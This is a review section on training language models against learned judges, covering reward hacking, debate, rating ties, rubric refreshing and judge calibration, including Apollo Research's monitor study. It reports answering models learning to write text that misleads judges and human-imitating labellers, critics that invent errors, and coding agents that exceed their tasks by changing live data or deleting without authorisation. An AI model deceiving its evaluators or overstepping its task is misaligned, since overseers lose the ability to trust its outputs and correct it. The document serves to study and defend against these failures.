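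The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The answering model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline run, its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add text meant to sway the verdict. By 30% of the way through training, one such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights stayed fixed, so the solutions must have caused this change.

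The team's remedy was a debate in which the same model also learns to act as a critic, arguing that a solution is wrong. The judge reads both the solution and the critique before deciding. If six of its eight verdicts favour the solution, the solution earns 0.75 and the critique 0.25. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only the first answer at deployment and discard the critic. The critic may therefore exaggerate or even lie, as long as its presence improves the solutions.

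With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A comparison run that rewarded correct final answers directly reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

The gain at the peak is only two percentage points. The plateau is more useful than that gain, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past it. Debate took longer to get there, partly because only half of each batch trained the solutions and partly because the team had to cut the learning rate by three quarters.

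The critic also learned to sway the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem and caused accuracy to collapse. The team then limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Critics still used emphatic formatting and overstated their case. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another told it to make the strongest case against them, but training produced the same adversarial behaviour with both.

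When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented errors and the judge accepted them. Letting the answering model write a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique.

All of this concerns problems with one right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that it will be harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective tasks, and developers most need a judge for those tasks.

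### Judges that reason before they rate

Liu and colleagues studied trained judges on such open-ended tasks. Without reference answers, they measured quality by the labeller's ratings. The reward hacking already described for the 14-billion-parameter judge happened with every judge that rated without reasoning, although with larger judges it generally came later, after the labeller's ratings had reached a higher peak. Neither a KL penalty on the answering model nor a rubric from the labeller for each request prevented it.

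Some reasoning judges had a different effect. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the labeller before it supplied any rewards, and how the labeller's ratings of the answering models then changed.

| Judge | Agreement with labeller | Labeller's ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fall |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fall |
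| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Fall |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Fall |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from labeller first | 85.94 | Rise |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from labeller first | 89.34 | Rise |

A judge's agreement with the labeller doesn't predict the outcome. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ in agreement by less than a point, yet the labeller's ratings moved in opposite directions when each supplied the reward. The difference between the judges was an earlier stage of fine-tuning on the labeller's written reasoning. The amount of reasoning also mattered. A judge that copied a low-effort version of the labeller, with about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer, led to worse hacking than one that wrote about 200.

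With the best judges, the labeller's ratings climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from late in the training of the Llama model that used the 4-billion-parameter judge. The model had largely stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the evaluator into giving it a high rating. The labeller still rated such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the tactic.

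The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a pairwise judge reached 86.2% on them with similar tactics. The other two answering models scored lower on the benchmark, so training doesn't always produce this result.

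A judge that learns to reason like its labeller may also learn the labeller's blind spots, so text that fools one would also fool the other. If so, the last two rows of the table also show over-optimisation, which went undetected because the measure of quality failed along with the reward.

### Ratings that no longer separate the answers

Training can also stall without any deception, because tied ratings give the answering model nothing to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged across groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical.

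Their example is a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Of its 28 pairs, 15 are tied (53.6%), but the group isn't uniform. The advantages are about +0.47 for each answer that scored 0.8, −0.28 for the one that scored 0.6 and −2.56 for the one that scored 0. The model can learn to avoid the worst answer, but it learns nothing about which of the top six is best.

A coarse scale produces more ties. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow five possible rewards, while ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion allow 41. In the study, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of models and subjects, and the uniformity rate in seven. They also led to a better answering model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of the two judges, they did so in seven of eight, although most of the gains were small. That judge's ratings matched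 the consensus of three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. The ratings apparently trained better models, despite being less accurate, because they separated more answers.

Asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one call saves money, but it raised the uniformity rate in all eight settings and produced the better answering model in only six of 16 comparisons.

Ties can arise at the top of the scale because the answering model has improved. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, checked 32,653 groups of eight answers during training and found identical rewards in 24.5% of them. In 95.5% of those groups, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1, while in 2.2% every answer scored 0.2 or below. The criteria had become so easy that the judge could no longer use them to tell the answers apart.

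### When near-ties turn into noise

Near-ties may be worse than exact ties, because group normalisation scales small rating differences up to full-sized advantages. Suppose two answers should be rated 0.86 and 0.84, and the judge's ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. The worse answer then gets the higher rating about 24% of the time. Averaging four ratings of each answer lowers this to about 8%, but takes four times the compute. If the answers are equally good, the advantages are just as large but entirely due to noise.

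*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that plan trips or write research reports. As an agent improves, its answers become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the team repeatedly scored one group of answers, the random variation in the judge's scores was about as large as the differences between answers.

Chen and colleagues' experiments offer indirect support. Their method, RACE, excludes groups with little variation in reward from the update, and its answering model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks. Training on every group lowered the average to 70.8. Groups with exact ties contribute nothing to the reward signal even when they are included, so most of that drop probably came from near-ties. A simpler version that filtered out only collapsed groups averaged 70.9, though it also changed other parts of the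 method.

### Ranking the answers against each other

*ArenaRL* ranks answers through a tournament instead of scoring each one separately. The judge compares two answers at a time, in both orders to cancel position bias. It first compares each answer with a reference answer that the model generated without random sampling, which gives a rough ranking. A knockout then pairs the highest-ranked answers with the lowest, so that good answers aren't eliminated early by other good ones. A group of eight needs 14 comparisons, half as many as comparing every pair. On travel tasks, agents trained with this scheme won 32.5% of comparisons with a baseline, while agents trained by comparing every pair won 32.9%.

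The final positions become evenly spaced rewards:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1},$$

where the best of $N$ answers has rank 0. With eight answers, the advantages always run from +1.53 to −1.53. No group is ever uniform, but the method also ranks answers that are equally good, and that ranking is noise at full strength. It also discards the size of the differences. Ranking helps, then, only to the extent that the judge compares answers more reliably than it scores them.

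The tournament seemed to help a great deal in the main experiments. On travel planning, the win rate after fine-tuning was 16.4%. The tournament raised it to 41.8%, while GRPO with separate scores left it at 16.4% and GSPO, a related algorithm, raised it to 17.2%. But the comparison isn't even, because the tournament judge was given the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge in the baselines was given only the final answer. On ordinary writing tasks, which involve no tools, the advantage was smaller (80.3 against 73.6 for GRPO). Other language models graded all the results, and they may share the judge's preferences.

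The debate study suggests that ranking doesn't cure reward hacking. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once, the answering model exploited the judge faster than in the baseline, probably because one solution has to win even if both are wrong, so the more persuasive one earns the reward. Training against Liu and colleagues' pairwise judge also produced a deceptive model. Ranking addresses ties and noisy scores, but it doesn't give the judge a new way to recognise misleading answers.

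### Training the judge on its own errors

A developer can look for a judge's weak points before the answering model exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method for doing this with ordinary reward models. A model that writes good answers generates new ones, and at each step the reward model's scores steer it towards wording that scores badly. This should produce good answers with undeservedly low scores. A second model, trained to prefer bad answers, produces bad answers with undeservedly high scores.

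Pathmanathan and Huang keep only the cases where the reward model misranks the new answer against the original pair, add them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrain. They search for errors on just 5% of the original pairs, chosen because the reward model fitted them best and they probably influenced it most.

The retrained models handled padding, repetition and misspelled words better on average, but capital letters slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs respectively. Answering models trained with the new rewards were slightly less harmful.

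The correct order is based on how the answers were made, and no human checks it, so an answer that was meant to be good but came out badly would add a wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim the result is robust to every kind of change. The search also takes place before the answering model is trained, and that model may find weaknesses the search missed.

### A critic that learns alongside the answering model

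A critic that keeps learning can adapt as the answering model changes. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic reads an answer and names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that would break a program. An external validator checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the answering model earns 0. If not, the rewards are swapped.

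The logic is that an answer meets all its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. Writing $R(a,c)$ for the validator's verdict on answer $a$ and requirement $c$, the aim is

$$\max_{\text{answering model}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,c)\big].$$

A perfect critic would make one check as informative as checking everything. Training with a critic raised the share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

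The table shows what happened with a 4-billion-parameter model when the researchers changed the critic or the validator.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained jointly | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

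The frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, partly because the model said less. With the jointly trained critic, the model stated more correct facts and far fewer wrong ones. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the answering model adapted to it. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Final scores on the HumanEval coding benchmark differed little, at 92.1% against 93.3%.

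The debate study also supports continuing to train the critic, since frozen critics did no better than no critic in its preliminary runs. In debate, the judge decides whether a criticism is right, so the critic can be rewarded for inventing an error. *RLAC* instead uses a validator to check the claim and gives no reward for invented errors. This is a strong safeguard where a validator exists, but there is no equivalent of a unit test for tact or good style. Training with random verdicts gave slightly worse results than no training.

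### Refreshing the criteria or the judge

When the criteria no longer separate good answers, a developer can write harder criteria. RACE does this during training. A single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes both the answers and the rubric for each prompt, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge applies the rubric. If the rewards for a group of answers barely differ, the program checks whether the answers themselves differ. It skips the group if they are similar, which suggests that the model has stopped exploring. If the answers differ, that suggests a poor rubric, so the program saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for later.

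Once enough groups bunch at high scores, training switches from answers to rubrics. The model writes several new rubrics for a saved prompt, and the judge uses each one to score the saved pair. If $m$ is the new gap between the two scores and $m_{\text{old}}$ the old one, the reward is

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

A new rubric earns the full reward if the gap it produces between the two answers' scores is at least as large as the old gap, or at least 0.05 if the old gap was smaller than that. A rubric that reverses the order loses reward. The old scores therefore decide which answer counts as better, and an arbitrary rule decides exact ties. This would be a serious flaw if most pairs were nearly tied, but only about 5% had a gap below 0.025.

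The new rubrics were more specific. One prompt was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. A rubric from a similar method that switched phases on a fixed schedule required "the correct maximum-area value". RACE's rubric gave the value, 144, and required an explanation of why a square is best. A weak judge can apply RACE's rubric much more easily.

After 500 updates to the answering model, 44% of groups were uniform under the fixed schedule and 22.4% under RACE, though the prompts differed. RACE's rate had been 24.2% near the start, so refreshing the rubrics kept saturation from growing but did not remove it. RACE's average benchmark score was 73.0, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the result is more convincing than one that relies on another judge.

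These results also show again that a static test of a judge may reveal little about how well it works as a training reward. An ordinary reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, a test of choosing between answers, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 with the small judge. Yet the answering model trained with the ordinary reward model averaged only 63.5.

RACE changes the rubrics and leaves the judge's weights alone. Retraining the judge on recent answers is the more obvious way to update it, but whether that helps depends on whether the labeller recognises the exploits. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with judges that didn't reason, the labeller recognised the exploits and marked them down, so fresh labels could have corrected the judge. With the best reasoning judges, the answers deceived the labeller too, so fresh labels would have taught the judge that the deceptive answers were good.

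## How to test a trained judge

A judge that agrees closely with its labeller can still be a poor reward or a poor filter, so one agreement score isn't enough. The usual measures also give conflicting results, because each one leaves out some kind of error.

### Five measures and what they miss

Suppose a judge rates complaints from 0 to 10 and the operator flags everything rated 7 or above as serious. Ten test complaints have reference labels of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, so half are serious. The table compares a judge that rates every complaint three points too low, one that always answers 6, and one whose ratings cluster near the middle (5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8).

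| Judge | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Serious complaints missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three points low | 1.00 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% |
| Always 6 | Undefined | 2.0 | −0.4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 50% |
| Squeezed | 0.97 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% |

Rank correlation compares only the order of the ratings. The low judge gets a perfect correlation, yet it flags only the complaint labelled 10. Moving the cut-off to 4 would remove every error, but the operator can't learn that from the correlation. REAL's correlation results have the same limit.

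Mean absolute error reflects the shift, but it ranks the low judge below the one that always answers 6, which can't tell any items apart. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, and it depends on how common serious items are. Separate miss and false-alarm rates describe a judge's performance at only one cut-off. For example, the squeezed judge misses one complaint in five at a cut-off of 7, but at 9 it would miss both complaints that qualify.

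The operator could detect this by computing the signed error at each level of the scale. The squeezed judge rates the complaint labelled 3 two points too high and those labelled 9 and 10 two points too low, and these errors nearly cancel in the overall mean.

A judge that supplies a reward mainly needs to rank several answers to the same prompt correctly. GRPO subtracts the mean of each group, so the low judge's constant error of three points disappears and it would supply a perfect reward. The squeezed judge would be worse, because it gives the same score to answers that differ in quality. Developers should measure correlation within each prompt, because a correlation across many prompts can be high merely because the judge recognises which prompts are easy.

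Signed error by level can make an accurate judge look biased. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 general models on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the models scored the lowest-marked fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks and the highest-marked fifth 216 points below. Some of that pattern would appear even with a perfect judge. An essay can land in the top fifth partly because its marker was generous, and an accurate judge would then score it lower.

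The remedy is to have two people mark every item, sort the items by one person's marks and measure the judge's error against the other's. When Sunkavalli did this on four sets of English essays, the bias towards middling scores remained in two sets, was absent from the third and was reversed in the fourth.

### Good rankings with the wrong pass rate

Some real judges also rate too low. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 models' scores had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, but their averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then estimated the average error in Nova Lite's scores from 100 essays with human marks and corrected for it. This cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got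 the wrong result.

Correcting a judge's scores by a constant amount can also be wrong for answers near a pass mark. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had six models judge solutions to German law cases, where 50 points out of 100 is a pass. One judge, Qwen3.5-397B, ranked 12 AI systems almost as the study's main judge did (rank correlation 0.92), but passed 88% of their solutions, while the main judge passed 62%. Correcting for its average leniency lowered its pass rate to 58%, which is below the main judge's.

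Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient towards solutions written by models alone. It scored them 18.2 points higher than human reviewers did, compared with 6.8 points higher for solutions written by people, with or without AI help. The 18.2 figure comes from only 15 solutions, but the gap is large. A developer who calibrated the judge on the solutions people wrote would remove little more than a third of its leniency towards those written by models alone.

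If the aim is only to estimate what share of answers is correct, a developer can correct the judge's pass rate directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR), measured on a human-labelled sample. If a share $\theta$ of answers is correct, the judge's pass rate is

$$p = \text{TPR}\,\theta + \text{FPR}\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

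The denominator is Youden's index, so the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% of them, and the formula corrects this to the true 50%.

Now suppose training makes the model's wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts half of them. The judge then passes 70% of all answers, and the formula with the old error rates gives 67%. The model seems to have improved by 17 points, but its accuracy hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences in the judge's error rates between models as the main risk of sharing one calibration set among them. A developer who tracks a model through training would need new human labels at several checkpoints.

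None of these corrections improves a judge's ranking. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of mapping a judge's scores onto a human scale, and the median rank correlation was 0.494 before and after mapping. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving the judges example essays with marks brought their scores much closer to the human ones, but the judges still couldn't rank the essays. The human marks also ranked the essays unreliably, which may explain part of the failure.

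### Apollo Research's calibration study

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in July 2026, compares 16 models as monitors of coding agents. It uses 2,904 transcripts of real coding sessions into which a model had inserted a failure, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. Each judge read the whole transcript with a rubric for that kind of failure and rated its severity from 1 to 10. The judges were general models with no training for the task, so the results are most relevant to choosing a labeller.

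Some models consistently rated more harshly than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models low ones. Two of the published cases show how this affects a cut-off. In one, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent committed a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Production pipeline | Public token |
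|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

With a cut-off of 7, GPT-5.5 flags both cases and Opus 4.8 flags neither. A lower cut-off would fix the result for Opus 4.8, but no cut-off would help GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, because each gave both cases the same rating. Apollo Research also found that the size of a judge's average error could vary by up to 0.9 points between kinds of failure, so one correction for all of them may not be enough.

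Averaging ratings from different models consistently worked better than averaging repeated ratings from one model. Repetition removes only the random part of a judge's error, so if a judge tends to rate two points too low, the average of a hundred of its ratings will still be about two points too low. Averaging it with a judge that tends to rate one point too high reduces the error to about half a point.

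The gain from averaging judges depends on how correlated their errors are. If two judges' errors have the same spread and a correlation of $c$, averaging multiplies the spread by $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Errors within the Claude family had correlations of up to 0.78. At that correlation, averaging two judges narrows the spread by only 6%, compared with 29% if their errors were uncorrelated. All of Apollo Research's best combinations mixed model families.

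Combining judges still gave only a modest improvement. The best single judge, GPT-5.5, had a mean absolute error of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the best pair and 0.82 for the best trio. Apollo Research chose and tested these combinations on the same transcripts, so the gains are probably a little too high. Combining judges is more useful when they are cheap, since a pair of inexpensive models often did better than one run of an expensive one.

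### When models also made the reference labels

Apollo Research's main caveat is that models produced the reference labels, so a judge scores well by agreeing with other models. The labelling process had details of the inserted failure that the judges lacked, so the presence of a failure is fairly certain, but its severity is still a matter of opinion. If the process rated recoverable damage too harshly, a judge that did the same would look better calibrated than a more sensible one.

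The team refined the process until its labels matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. This is reassuring about gross errors, but one error in 100 is also compatible with an error rate of about 5%, or some 150 transcripts. Only 45 transcripts had a severity of 10, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two of them. A developer who cares most about catastrophic failures would need to deliberately check many more of those cases.

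In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that having a person review a model's proposed label doesn't remove the circularity. A reviewer who sees a plausible score of 6 may accept it, even if they would have given a 4 on a blank form. She proposes that people decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, while a model does the repetitive work of finding them in each answer.

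Adding more models as checkers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked a set of labels. All 14 recognised about 58% of the valid labels, but every model missed the same 26% of the invalid ones, so no vote or average among them could have caught those errors.

Blind human ratings can reveal that a labeller is consistently harsh, as well as some of the faults that models share, but they can't supply a single right answer where experts disagree. In the German law study, three reviewers' marks for the same solution spanned an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The reliability of the marks was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, so several opinions on fewer items may be a better use of money than one opinion on many. People can also be misled by persuasive text, especially if they have too little time for the task.

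### Changing the scale, the prompt or the model

Test results may not carry over to a judge with a different prompt or rating scale. In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 10 reasoning models with prompts of three lengths in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* One task was to rate how positive or how toxic a sentence was, on one of four scales. They converted all ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with the average of each sentence's 10 or 15 human ratings.

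On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.11 points from the human mean. But changing the scale alone could shift the judge's mean by up to 0.93 points. Rating toxicity from −3 to 3 caused most of that shift, perhaps because models took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29. Longer prompts that explained the scale also reduced the problem.

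In the other task, the judge had to decide whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, given the right answer to each. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design scored below 92.7%. The kinds of error varied much more than accuracy did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models.

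A share of errors can mislead, so the table converts it into counts.

| Setting | Verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, all models | 12,000 | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| Longest prompt, all models | 12,000 | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 3,600 | 208 | 6 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 3,600 | 65 | 93 | 95.6% |

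The longest prompt removed 81 wrongful acceptances but added 150 wrongful rejections. That may be acceptable for a reward, since the experiments with corrupted unit tests suggested that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never rejected a correct answer but accepted three times as many wrong ones as GPT-5.6 Terra. Another Gemini model wrote all the answers, so a preference for its own family may have contributed to this leniency.

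The high accuracy is also partly circular. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its label, which was how 553 of the 600 items were labeled. On the 47 that the researchers resolved by hand, average accuracy was 64.4%. The judges were given the right answer, so their consensus was probably sound in most cases, but the 47 harder items better show how they handle doubtful cases.

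A hosted model can also change when its provider updates it. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study. A trained judge with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, but the labeller used to train it might.

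### Newer answering models and unseen questions

Developers train a judge on answers from particular models and often use it to judge answers from those models' successors. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a competition mathematics problem. The training answers came from weaker, mostly older models, and the judges were then tested on answers from stronger ones. In all nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers.

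That drop could have occurred because the judges were out of date or because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers and repeating the test distinguishes these explanations. One Llama judge trained by supervised fine-tuning had lost 4.1 points, and retraining recovered only 0.3, so the new answers were probably harder to judge. The same model trained with DPO had lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0 from retraining. Across all nine combinations, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points.

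The retrained judges did nearly as well as the old ones on older answers, scoring from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Continuing to train an existing judge on new answers also worked fairly well, cutting the Llama judge's drop on stronger answers from 5.5 points to 2.9.

Judges' performance fell more when the questions were new. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from the training set, then on answers to questions outside it. Between the two tests, the change in performance ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 10.2, and the largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, generally lost the most. A test set that shares questions with the training data can therefore make a judge look several points better than it is, even if every answer is new.

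These judges compared pairs and learned from supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Judges trained with reinforcement learning may lose more or less, and their ratings could shift up or down in ways a pairwise test can't detect. Training against a judge also moves the answers away from those in any fixed test set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the training prompts or the answering model's current outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

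### An order of checks before using a judge as a reward

The cheapest checks should come first, since a judge that fails them doesn't need the expensive ones.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Choose the judge's weights, prompt and scale, and the version of the labeller. A change to any of them means testing again.
2. **Look at the ratings.** Plot their histogram for signs of collapse, and compare the mean absolute error with that of the best constant rating.
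3. **Check the reference labels.** Have at least two people rate a sample without seeing the labeller's ratings. Include extra items from rare levels, and some where the judge and labeller agree, because they may share a mistake.
4. **Measure both kinds of error.** If the judge will also act as a filter, count misses and false alarms at the intended cut-off. With 100 serious items, a measured miss rate of 20% has a margin of about eight points either way. Then look at signed error by level, correct any steady offset and test the correction on different items.
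5. **Split the results.** Repeat the measurements for each kind of failure and each answering model, using questions that were absent from the judge's training.
6. **Test on groups of answers.** Sample several answers per training prompt from the model that will be trained. Compare the judge's order within each group with people's preferences, and check the tie rate.
7. **Run a short training trial.** Have people grade answers from several checkpoints without seeing the judge's ratings. If the ratings rise while the human grades stall or fall, stop and read the highest-rated answers.

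The last two checks need to be repeated during the full run, because by then the answering model will be writing answers unlike any in the earlier tests.
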